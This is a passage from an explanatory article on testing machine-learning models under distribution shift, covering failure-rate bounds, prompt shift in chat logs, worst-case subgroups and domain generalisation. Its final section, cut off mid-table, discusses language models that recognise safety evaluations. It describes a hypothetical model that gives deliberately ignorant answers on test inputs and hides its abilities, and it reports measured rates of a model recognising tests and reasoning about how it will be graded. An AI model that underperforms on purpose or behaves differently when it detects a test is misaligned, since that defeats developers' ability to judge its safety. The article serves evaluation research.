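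In this method, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest chance by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a chance of 10^−4 and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. The next tenfold increase shrinks it by a quarter again, to −2.25, which gives the riskiest of 10,000 prompts a chance of about 0.6 per cent. By the same rule, the riskiest of 100,000 has a chance of about 2 per cent.

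When the risk at 90,000 prompts was forecast from only 900, 86 per cent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend on the ten riskiest prompts in the sample, so a different sample may give a different answer. They also rely on the assumption that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

### What the calculation assumes

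The limit of 3/n is valid only if the tester chose the cases at random and independently. A sample of user complaints is not random, nor is a sample of conversations from users who agreed to share them. Independence is easier to overlook. If 3,000 conversations come from 300 users, ten each, and the model always fails for some users and never for others, the sample is only as informative as 300 independent cases. If the test finds no failures, the limit is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

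*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) examines 456 recorded runs of AI agents and finds no violations of one of the rules it checks. It still lists the risk of bad outcomes in deployment as not established, because the runs are clustered by task and there is no deployment distribution to relate them to. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tests a system that turns written descriptions into engineering models. All 604 test cases eventually passed an automatic check, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5 per cent, but the paper limits this bound to cases drawn from the mixture of prompts and language models in the test.

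The labels also have to be right. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the people labelling a model's outputs notice only 60 per cent of its failures, then finding none in a sample of 3,000 puts the upper bound on the true failure rate at 0.17 per cent, rather than 0.1 per cent.

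Checking whether a model followed a written rule may not show whether it did the right thing. The study of agent runs found no violations in the 181 runs where a rule required the agent to check usage before refuelling. But in one of those runs, the agent checked usage and then refuelled even though its own reading indicated that it shouldn't.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of incidents by multiplying a model's failure rate by the expected number of queries. It does so under three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any failure to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. Readers can't tell from the number of incidents alone which definition the tester used.

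Correct answers may be hard to obtain. Hubinger suggested that a person could check the model's justification for its answer instead of working out the answer themselves. Shah was reluctant to rely on this, because that would mean assuming that an answer is right if it convinces a person.

Finally, a sample represents later uses only if the distribution stays stable. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4 to 49.2 per cent of tasks, and requests to write text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 per cent. A failure rate measured in April would have described a different mix of tasks from September's. Continuing to sample addresses this by keeping each estimate recent.

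### How much prompts differ

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) introduces LENS, the most direct attempt to measure such changes and their effects on language models. The data come from *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of a million conversations whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. Seegmiller and Preum took 479,000 different English opening prompts from it, each with the model's reply.

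They divided the prompts in three ways:

- **Time.** They sorted the prompts by date into twelve equal groups, trained models on earlier groups and tested them on a later one.
- **User group.** They grouped users by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, then trained on one group and tested on another.
- **Place.** They trained on prompts from one of nine regions, such as California, Paris or Tokyo, and tested on another.

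This gave 192 combinations of training and test data, with 27 training sets. They trained three open models on each training set, 81 in total. For each combination, they also trained a comparison model on other prompts that matched the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which of the two models gave the better answer to each of 100 test prompts, or declared a tie.

MAUVE measures how similar collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values for more similar collections. Random samples of prompts from the whole collection scored 0.96.

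| Difference between training and test | Combinations | MAUVE | Model lost | Model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate was 73 per cent. This is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model lost to one trained on matching data, not a fall in accuracy. A model can give a good answer and still lose if the other answer is slightly better. Two equally good models that tied 16 per cent of the time would each lose 42 per cent, so a loss rate of 44 per cent for time indicates only a small disadvantage. Excluding ties, the model trained on matching data won about 54 per cent of the comparisons for time and 98 per cent for user groups.

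Prompts from different user groups differed slightly less than prompts from different times, yet the loss rate for user groups was twice as high. Part of the reason may be that both models in a time comparison were trained on data from some of the same months, whereas the training sets for user groups and places did not overlap.

Heavy users are another possible explanation. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but not prompts that differed by a few words. When they read a sample, they found that high-volume users often sent variations of one template. If some variations were in the matching model's training set and others in the test set, that model was tested on prompts nearly identical to ones it had trained on. Its advantage would then come from training on a few people's templates, and might be little evidence about the group as a whole. Keeping all of a user's prompts on one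 side of the split, and removing near-duplicates, would show how much this matters.

Some of the difference between places may come from language, since one of the supposedly English prompts from Paris printed in the paper is in French.

The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each received 5,000 to 10,000 examples in this training. This imitates a small company's customer-service model reasonably well. A large general-purpose chatbot has learned from far more varied prompts and may lose much less performance when its users change. The AI judge also adds uncertainty, since it may rate an answer in the familiar format above another that a user would find equally useful. LENS therefore gives good evidence that prompts differ by time, user and place, but weaker evidence about how much harm those differences do.

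### Whose use to sample

A few people can greatly influence a collection of real use. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that 34 per cent of WildChat's English conversations involved fiction, but only 7.1 per cent did when they counted one conversation per user. Of the users who asked for fiction, 2 per cent were responsible for more than 80 per cent of the fiction conversations.

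Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. A tester who wants to know how often the model fails should sample conversations, because a heavy user's conversations make up much of the traffic. To find out how many people the model serves badly, the tester should sample users first and then their conversations. The tester should also check for accounts run by scripts. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) removed 5,777 apparently scripted accounts from WildChat, about 6 per cent of its accounts.

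Outsiders often use WildChat because companies keep their own logs private, but it is a poor substitute for the logs of any particular product. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users were most like Copilot's most active ones. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6 per cent of conversations in WildChat and 3.5 per cent in Copilot. *Clio* (2024), a study of how people use Anthropic's Claude, reported that many WildChat conversations were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which was not among the most common tasks on Claude. A random sample of WildChat comes from WildChat's own deployment distribution, so a developer using it to test another product would need evidence that the two sets of users are similar.

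### Splits by hospital, camera and date

A developer with no deployment data can divide existing data by something that will change in deployment, such as the hospital, camera location or date. WILDS, the 2021 collection that includes the tumour images from several hospitals, made this approach common. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) notes that in the collection's wildlife photographs, no camera location in the test set appears in training. The satellite images in WILDS are divided by date, and *Suitability Filter* (2025) follows that division, training on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013.

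These splits are still in use, but later work has found complications. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) points out that wildlife cameras with few pictures also often have very uneven numbers of each species, with some missing altogether, so low accuracy at such a camera may have little to do with the new scenery. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) crops the wildlife photographs because their frames reveal where they were taken. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces Wilds-FS-X, which combines new camera locations with species absent from training to test whether a model can recognise familiar animals in new places and also flag unfamiliar ones.

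Natural splits contain changes that really happened, but usually very few of them. Tens of thousands of images from one held-out hospital still test the model at only one hospital. Even if a model works well at five randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 45 per cent of hospitals, by the same calculation as for 3,000 cases. More images from the same five would not lower that limit.

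A split by date most closely imitates a launch, since the developer trains on everything before the date and tests on what came later. Repeating it with several dates shows how quickly performance declines as the training data age. To apply the result to the next launch, the developer must assume the coming year will bring changes like those of past years. That assumption is reasonable for slow trends, but it would have failed for hospital data in early 2020.

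### Estimating accuracy without labels

After launch, inputs are usually plentiful but labels are scarce, so several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy without labelling the new inputs. Average thresholded confidence, for example, starts with labelled validation examples. If the model is right on 90 per cent of these examples, the method finds the confidence level that 90 per cent of its answers exceed. If only 75 per cent of answers in deployment exceed that level, the method predicts an accuracy of 75 per cent. Another method, agreement, uses how often different models give the same answer.

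In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. They used rank correlation to check whether each method ranked the models in the right order. A correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the method tended to rank worse models above better ones. They called a method effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7.

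| Dataset | Shift | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | Repeated data collection | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from other times and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
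| CheXpert | Worst-served group of X-ray patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did well on artificial distortions, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them, but often failed on natural changes. Yu, Li and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains the failures on groups of people. Models trained on the CelebA photographs learn to associate blond hair with women, and then confidently label blond men as not blond. A method that relies on the model's confidence will count those errors as correct. Ben-David and colleagues proved that this problem is unavoidable in general, because unlabelled inputs do not show which answers are right.

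A high rank correlation also does not mean that the predicted accuracy is close to the true accuracy. A method that overestimated every model by 20 points could still rank them perfectly.

Confidence is more useful for deciding which cases to label. Suppose a model is unsure about 5 per cent of its cases. The tester labels 1,500 of these and 1,500 of the others, all chosen at random, and finds failure rates of 6 per cent in the first group and 0.2 per cent in the second. The estimated overall failure rate is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.2, or about 0.5 per cent. This method examines many more of the likely failures than a simple random sample would. The estimate remains valid even if confidence is a poor guide to failure, because the tester chose at random within each group and weighted the groups by their true sizes.

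### Before launch and after it

Before launch, the tester can at best sample a pilot or beta test. Jones and colleagues point out that this does not deal with changes over time. The people who join a pilot may also differ from later users.

Designers can instead model the conditions they expect. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing a system's operating conditions, giving each a probability, and weighting existing test results to match. For example, if a car fails 4 per cent of its night tests and 1 per cent of its day tests, and half the tests are at night, its raw average failure rate is 2.5 per cent. If the designer expects only a tenth of driving to be at night, the weighted average is 1.3 per cent. The result again depends on the designer's beliefs about deployment, but others can dispute those beliefs because they are written down as numbers.

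After launch, failures may harm people before a sample reveals them. If reviewers check one conversation in 10,000 at random, an average of 10,000 failures will have occurred by the time they find the first. This holds for any failure rate, because a lower rate only means the failures take longer to accumulate. Random checks are therefore a poor way to discover failures that must not happen even once. They estimate average performance, and Hubinger accepted that a guarantee about the worst case would have to come from elsewhere.

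Privacy restricts who can do the checking. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for searching chat logs, turned up a WildChat user who apparently worked for an immigration firm and had disclosed sensitive information about clients. A company can keep such logs internal, but then outside evaluators have nothing to sample. It can instead ask users for consent, but that changes who is in the sample. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures to chatbots, warns that WildChat's way of collecting data may have encouraged people to use its chatbot for sensitive or forbidden tasks. Companies that sample their own traffic can also use it to build safety evaluations that are harder for a model to distinguish from real use.

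A deployed model also changes the inputs it receives. Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's conversations concern legal questions, and it fails on 20 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest, for an overall failure rate of 2.9 per cent. If the people with legal questions leave, the rate falls to 1 per cent, even though the model has not improved. A better model may also attract harder questions and so appear to get worse. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the changes in Copilot's use came mostly from new users with different habits, while the habits of individual users changed little. Reporting failure rates separately for each kind of task helps distinguish a change in the model from a change in its users.

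The same problem affects a developer who tests a new model on conversations logged with the old one, because each message after the first responds to what the old model said. LENS avoided this by using only first messages, but people may learn to phrase those differently for a different model. To measure this, a developer can randomly assign users to the old or the new model and compare what they write. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) used this design with 2,059 people, who tried to reproduce a picture with one of three versions of an image generator, without knowing which.

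## Testing against a whole range of possible changes

A developer can sample real use only after deploying a model or at least running a pilot. Before then, the designer can use existing data to calculate how badly the model would do under many possible changes, rather than on one shifted test set. The designer defines an uncertainty set, which is a set of distributions around the one the data came from, and looks for the distribution in it on which the model does worst. Yu and colleagues point out that if the set includes the deployment distribution, the model can do no worse in deployment than in this worst case.

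### The worst subgroup of a given size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, measure a model's highest average error over any subgroup that makes up at least a share α (alpha) of the data. The designer chooses α and the attributes Z that can define a subgroup, such as a patient's age and race. If μ(Z) is the model's average error on cases with attributes Z, the worst-case error is

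W(α) = the highest average of μ(Z) under any distribution Q for which P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ and a ≥ α

Here P is the distribution of Z in the data, and Q′ describes the rest of the population. The condition means that no kind of case can be more than 1/α times as common in Q as in P.

Suppose a model is wrong on 5 per cent of easy inputs, which make up 90 per cent of the data, and on 40 per cent of hard inputs, which make up the other 10 per cent. Its average error is 8.5 per cent. The worst subgroup containing at least 20 per cent of the data consists of all the hard inputs and an equal number of easy ones, so its error is the average of 40 and 5 per cent, or 22.5 per cent.

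A second model might have the same average error but be wrong on 2 per cent of one kind of input, which makes up three quarters of the data, and on 28 per cent of the rest. The table compares the two models' worst-case errors, in per cent:

| Smallest subgroup allowed (α) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 12 | 15 |
| 20% | 22.5 | 28 |
| 10% | 40 | 28 |
| 5% | 40 | 28 |

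The first model looks better if α is above about 15 per cent, and the second if it is below. Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest using a known group to choose α. In a dataset of patients on the blood thinner warfarin, the rarest combination of race and an age of at least 50 made up 5 per cent of patients, so an α of 5 per cent would cover every group of that size. The designer can also set an error limit and find the smallest α at which a model stays within it. With a limit of 15 per cent, the first model is acceptable for every subgroup that makes up at least 35 per cent of the data, and the second for every subgroup that makes up at least 50 per cent.

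W(α) is a form of conditional value at risk, a measure that investors use for the average loss on, say, the worst 5 per cent of days. Here it is the average of μ(Z) over the worst share α of the data. A standard result gives the same quantity as

W(α) = the minimum over η of { η + (1/α) × the average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0) }

The tester can therefore search for one number, η (eta), instead of through infinitely many subgroups. For the first model and an α of 20 per cent, the minimum is at η = 5 and equals 5 + (0.1 × 35)/0.2 = 22.5.

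The choice of attributes matters as much as α. If Z is so detailed that it identifies every case, the worst 20 per cent of cases will contain all of a model's mistakes, and the worst-case error will be 8.5/20, or 42.5 per cent, for any model with an average error of 8.5 per cent. The measure then provides no information beyond the average error. If Z leaves out something important, the measure can miss a serious weakness. In the cow-and-camel collection, a classifier that uses only the background is wrong on 5 per cent of the grass pictures and 5 per cent of the sand pictures. With the background as the only attribute, its worst-case error is 5 per cent for every α. With both the background and the animal as attributes, the worst-case error is 25 per cent for an α of 20 per cent, and 100 per cent for an α of 5 per cent.

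In practice, the tester sees whether the model was right in each case but not the average error for each kind of case. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore use one part of the data to train a second model that predicts the error from Z, and use this model to select the cases with the highest predicted error in another part. They then correct the estimate with the actual errors in the selected cases.

### Weak subgroups in hospital and satellite data

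Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, used worst-case subgroups to examine a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. They built the model themselves to imitate a system that 19 hospitals had deployed. They evaluated it on 60,998 admissions to five hospitals and allowed 91 attributes to define a subgroup, including other illnesses, age and source of admission.

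The model's score was the chance that it ranked a random patient who deteriorated above a random patient who did not. It scored 0.986 over all patients and 0.919 over the worst 5 per cent. The minimum acceptable score was set at 0.944, the score of a simpler model, and the model fell below it when the worst subset shrank to about 10 per cent of patients. A rule-learning program then described that subset using 13 overlapping subgroups. The model scored lowest, at 0.81, on 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the subgroups were defined by two or more attributes, so checking one attribute at a time would have missed them.

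Adding training data from the worst subgroup largely closed the gap, which suggests that these patients were not impossible to predict. The method can still miss a subgroup on which the model performs poorly. When the researchers planted one in artificial data, the method found it in 83.4 per cent of trials, while an exhaustive search found it in 94.6 per cent. But the exhaustive search takes far longer when there are many attributes, and in the hospital data it returned 748 subgroups, many with largely the same patients.

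Li, Namkoong and Xia tested whether worst-case error could help choose a model for later use. They compared four satellite image classifiers on images taken up to 2013, and then on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–18 | Loss in Africa, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on CLIP | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
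| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant risk minimisation | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

On the earlier pictures, the third model had the lowest average loss, but the CLIP model had the lowest worst-case loss. The CLIP model was also the most accurate on the later pictures, both overall and in Africa. This is one comparison of four models, and the researchers included the CLIP model because earlier work had already found it robust. Even so, the older data contained useful information that was lost in the average.

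On the warfarin data, the researchers compared linear regression with three other methods for predicting the right dose. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex methods even on the worst 5 per cent of patients. However, every method did much worse on those patients than on average, with a loss up to six times as high.

### Changing one part of the data and keeping the rest

A worst-case subgroup may differ from the full population in ways the designer considers irrelevant. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) examined how a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, would perform if doctors ordered laboratory tests differently for the same kinds of patient. An unrestricted search selected a subgroup with a very different mix of ages, which would not answer that question.

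The method divides the variables into those whose distribution stays fixed, those whose distribution may change, and the rest. For the sepsis model, the distribution of demographics and disease stayed fixed, while the probability of a test order could vary for each kind of patient. The method then searches for the subgroup of a given size on which the model performs worst, considering only subgroups with the same demographics and disease rate as the full population.

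They checked the method at a second hospital with similar patients, where doctors ordered tests for 23 per cent of patients, compared with 11 per cent at the first. Using only data from the first hospital, they found that the worst 39 per cent of cases also had an ordering rate of 23 per cent. The model's estimated accuracy on those cases was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. However, they chose the subgroup size using the second hospital's ordering rate, which a designer would not know before deployment. The close match may also be partly luck, because a real hospital will not necessarily order tests in the worst possible way. Li, Namkoong and Xia dispute the proof behind the estimator, and if they are right, its confidence intervals are in doubt.

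Even a narrowly defined change can have an absurd worst case. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which the worst possible change in medical testing is for doctors to test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The paper addresses this by limiting how far the testing rates can move, which requires the designer to know what range is realistic.

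### How small a change would cause a failure

Stability measures reverse the calculation. The designer sets the highest acceptable error, and the method finds the smallest shift that would push the model past it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define stability as

I(y) = the minimum of KL(Q‖P) over all distributions Q under which the average error is at least y

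The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q is from the original distribution P. It is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of each case's probability under Q divided by its probability under P. The smallest harmful shift multiplies each case's probability by a factor proportional to exp(λR), where R is the error or loss and λ is just large enough for the average of R under Q to reach y.

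For the first model in the earlier example, the average error reaches 15 per cent when the share of hard inputs rises from 10 to 28.6 per cent. The divergence is

0.286 × ln(0.286/0.1) + 0.714 × ln(0.714/0.9) ≈ 0.135

The chance that 100 random inputs from the original distribution would contain so many hard ones is at most exp(−13.5), or a little over one in a million. For the second model, the share of hard inputs has to rise from 25 to 50 per cent, a divergence of 0.144. The second model is therefore slightly more stable by this measure, but the first model did better in the comparison by subgroup size, which used the same limit of 15 per cent. The subgroup measure depends on how many times more common the hard inputs become, which is 2.9 for the first model and 2 for the second, while the divergence also depends on how common they were to begin with. The choice of distance can therefore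 change which model looks more robust.

Namkoong and colleagues argue that engineers find it easier to set a tolerable error than a plausible size of shift. They compare this to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which convinced people partly because only an unrealistically strong hidden factor could explain it away. It is harder to judge whether a divergence of 0.135 is realistic than to judge a hidden factor, so the designer should also describe the harmful shift, for example as a rise in hard inputs from 10 to 29 per cent. The estimate is also less reliable when the error limit is high, because it then depends on a few extreme cases.

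### Changing the inputs themselves

The methods described so far change only how often cases occur. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also allows the inputs themselves to change. Its method assigns one penalty to altering an input and another to changing its weight, then finds the combination of changes that pushes the model's error past the limit with the smallest total penalty. Making either penalty infinite restricts the method to the other kind of change.

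The penalties that the test places on altering inputs and reweighting examples affect which model looks most stable. Blanchet and colleagues trained neural networks in three ways to predict the incomes of people in California. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered examples, gave the most stable model when the penalty for altering inputs was low. A method that gives more weight to examples with high error did best when the penalty for reweighting was low. Both methods gave more stable models than ordinary training.

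The same approach can test one input feature at a time. One of the features the income models were most sensitive to was whether a person was American Indian. The researchers therefore compared racial groups and found that one network was 82 per cent accurate overall but 72 per cent accurate for the group on which it did worst.

*Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) describes a related way to construct new worst-case examples, by training a model to move existing examples towards higher error while limiting how far they move. Such methods can produce inputs that the original data lack, but an input that is mathematically close to a real one may never occur in practice. Blanchet and colleagues also assume that the right answer stays the same when an input changes, which would be wrong if a small change made a scan of a healthy organ show a diseased one.

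A person who edits the examples by hand can check both points. In a contrast set, someone who knows the task makes several small edits to a test example, most of which change the right answer, and labels each version. For instance, they might change "The film was gripping to the end" to "The film was gripping for ten minutes". A classifier that relies on the word "gripping" could get the first sentence right but would get the second wrong. The usual strict score counts a set only if the model gets every version right, so it is lower than an ordinary score. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, will get all of a set of four right only 66 per cent of the time.

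A counterfactual pair is two examples that differ in one chosen factor, such as the background behind a cow in the earlier check for shortcuts. The right answer is sometimes different for the two examples. For example, replacing "he" with "she" should not affect a loan decision, but it may properly affect the interpretation of a blood test.

The designer can also make an edit that should not matter, such as adding a polite phrase to a question, and check that the answer stays the same. The typing errors that lowered Llama's accuracy on exam questions were edits of this kind. This check can use unlabelled inputs, because the designer does not need to know the right answer. But a model that gives the same answer to everything will pass, so the check works best alongside edits that should change the answer.

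| Test | What the designer must know |
|---|---|
| Contrast set | The right answer to every edited version, and which small edits would expose a weakness |
| Counterfactual pair | Which factor to change, how to change it without altering anything else, and whether the right answer should change |
| Irrelevant edit | That the edit leaves the right answer unchanged |

These tests cover only the edits that someone thought of. Combining edits gives a much wider range, but it can make the test far too strict. Ten optional edits give 1,024 versions of each example. A model with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on each version would get all 1,024 right for only about 3 examples in 100,000.

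### How many domains are enough

A designer can also define the range of changes as a family of domains, such as all the hospitals in a country. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) work out how many randomly chosen domains a developer needs to train a classifier that does well in nearly all domains in the family. The number depends on a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension.

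Let τ (tau) be the highest acceptable error and m a margin. A classifier clearly passes a domain if its error there is below τ − m, and fails if its error is above τ. The developer's set of possible classifiers shatters a group of domains if, for every way of dividing the group in two, some classifier clearly passes all the domains in one part and fails all those in the other. The domain shattering dimension, d, is the size of the largest group the set can shatter.

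For example, let τ be 30 per cent and m be 10 points. To shatter two hospitals, the set must contain a classifier with an error below 20 per cent at both, one with an error above 30 per cent at both, and, for each hospital, one with an error below 20 per cent there and above 30 per cent at the other. If every classifier with an error below 20 per cent at one hospital has an error of at most 30 per cent at the other, the set cannot shatter the pair. The dimension is therefore low when success in some domains is a good predictor of success in others.

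The theorem applies to a developer who draws n domains at random and chooses the classifier whose highest error across them is lowest. It assumes that some classifier in the set has an error of at most τ − m in every domain, with a small allowance for measurement error. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all domains in which the chosen classifier's error exceeds τ is at most

a constant × (d × log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

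Dwork and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general, although the proof sometimes requires adding a few domains to the family. The dimension d is at most a constant times v × log(1/m), where v is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is.

The result depends on choosing by the highest error. Suppose one classifier has an error of 30 per cent in every domain, and another makes no errors in half the domains but has an error of 50 per cent in the rest. Ordinary training on the pooled data would select the second because its average error is lower, even though it fails in half the domains.

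The theorem shows how the required number of domains grows, but it does not give a usable number, because the constant is unknown and d is generally hard to compute. If the constant were 1 and d were 3, even 1,000 domains would guarantee only that the classifier fails in no more than about 15 per cent of domains. Testing a finished model takes far fewer domains. If the model passes in all of 59 randomly chosen domains that played no part in its training, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 5 per cent of domains. The calculation is the same as for a sample of individual cases. The developer in the theorem needs more domains because they use the same ones both to choose the classifier and to judge it.

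Both results assume that all domains, including future ones, are independent random draws from one fixed distribution. Dwork and colleagues wanted to help research from well-funded medical centres carry over to remote communities. But if all the data come from leading medical centres, they are not a random sample of the places where doctors will use the model, so the guarantee does not apply to the remote communities.

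### Choosing the range

These methods still require beliefs about deployment. Reweighting cannot represent inputs absent from the data. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria point out that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department. Altering inputs or sampling more domains can add new cases, but the designer still has to decide which alterations are realistic or which domains belong to the family. The designer also has to assume how the right answers in the two distributions are related, which was unknown in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. For example, a designer who calculates worst-case subgroup performance assumes that the model's average error for each kind of case will be the same in deployment.

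The range can also be too narrow even when the data contain every relevant kind of case. Cows on sand make up 2.5 per cent of the original cow-and-camel collection and 47.5 per cent of the reversed test, so they become 19 times as common. With an α of 20 per cent, no kind of picture can become more than five times as common. The background classifier's worst-case error within that range is 25 per cent, but its error on the reversed test is 95 per cent. The range includes the reversed test only if α is about 5 per cent or less.

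The range can also be too broad. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) warns that training against too broad a set makes a model overly cautious, and that too narrow a set misses real variation. In testing, a broad set can make every model look bad, because almost any model does poorly on some small group of cases. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that the worst case is difficult to define, because the best achievable score differs between groups of patients.

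Comparing the model with an existing alternative on the same cases helps show whether poor results come from a weak model or from hard cases. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria compared their sepsis model with qSOFA, a simple warning score already in use, on the subgroups where the model did worst. The model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every subgroup size, so a hospital choosing between the two would have had reason to prefer the model, even though its accuracy fell on those patients. A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading. *ControlledShifts* points out that a weak model may lose little accuracy under a shift because its accuracy was already low.

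The main advantage over a single shifted test is that the designer has to state the assumption in a form that others can change. The designer can publish W(α) for many values of α, and a hospital that expects its patients to differ more from the original patients can use a smaller α. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proposes also measuring how steeply the worst-case error begins to rise as the range expands from zero. The designer then doesn't have to choose a size for the range, but the result still depends on how the designer defines the range.

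## Testing models that can tell a test from real use

Large language models can often tell from the text they receive that someone is testing them, and they may then behave differently. A cow classifier, by contrast, treats a photograph the same way whether it comes from a test or from a camera in a barn. Changed behavior during testing is mainly a problem for safety evaluations, which help developers decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

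### Why safety evaluations are out-of-distribution tests

A safety evaluation puts a model in a constructed situation and records its behaviour. For example, a tester might invent a company, let the model manage the company's email, and leave in the inbox a password the model isn't allowed to use. The tester wants to predict what the model will do at real companies, including in situations nobody has met yet, so the conclusion is about a different distribution from the one tested.

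*Broadening the training set for alignment* uses a network that learns to recognise forks to illustrate how far tests can be from real use. A new fork of a similar design, seen from familiar angles, is only slightly out-of-distribution, and the article puts most evaluations of language models at about this distance. A wooden fork with two tines, lit from behind and seen from below, is much further away. The article compares this larger shift to training a model as a chatbot and hoping its good behaviour will carry over to running the world.

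### A look-up table and a model that recognises tests

Two deliberately unrealistic examples show what a tester has to assume when they see only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose the tester has a fixed set of questions to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

In one example, the model answers every test question like an expert, but it is only a look-up table that pairs each of those questions with an answer. It can't answer any other question, so the test greatly overstates the danger. In the other example, the model checks whether each input belongs to the test and sends those that do to a component that gives ignorant answers. It uses its full knowledge to answer everything else, so the test misses the danger completely.

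The evidence that models generalise well beyond their training data also comes from evaluations. A model trained on one distribution, D1, that does well on another, D2, may still do poorly on a third, D3, and testing it on D3 would leave the same question about D4.

Like Hubinger's argument about training sets, this is logically correct, but how much it matters in practice depends on what the tester must assume to rule out each example.

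The tester can easily rule out the look-up table by writing new questions after the developer has finished the model, because the table cannot contain answers to questions that did not exist when it was made. If the test has 50 new multiple-choice questions with four options each, the chance of guessing them all correctly is about 1 in 10^30. The tester still has to assume that ability on these questions carries over to other kinds of questions, but can test some of those too.

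New questions don't rule out a model that recognises tests, because it may recognise the style of the questions. The tester needs a different assumption: that the model cannot tell the test from real use, that nothing in its training would make it behave differently in the two, or that such behaviour would leave traces in its written reasoning or internal activity. The model's test answers cannot establish any of these.

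Adding more tests doesn't help much either. Passing twenty varied evaluations is usually good evidence about how a model will do on a twenty-first. But if the model recognised all twenty as tests, its results are weak evidence about how it will behave in deployment, where it won't see the signs of a test.

### How often models recognise tests

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave separate copies of the model finished transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also checked how often the original model's reasoning said that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the model's work. The table gives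 the results as percentages of transcripts:

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00 | 0 | 29.06 |
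| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

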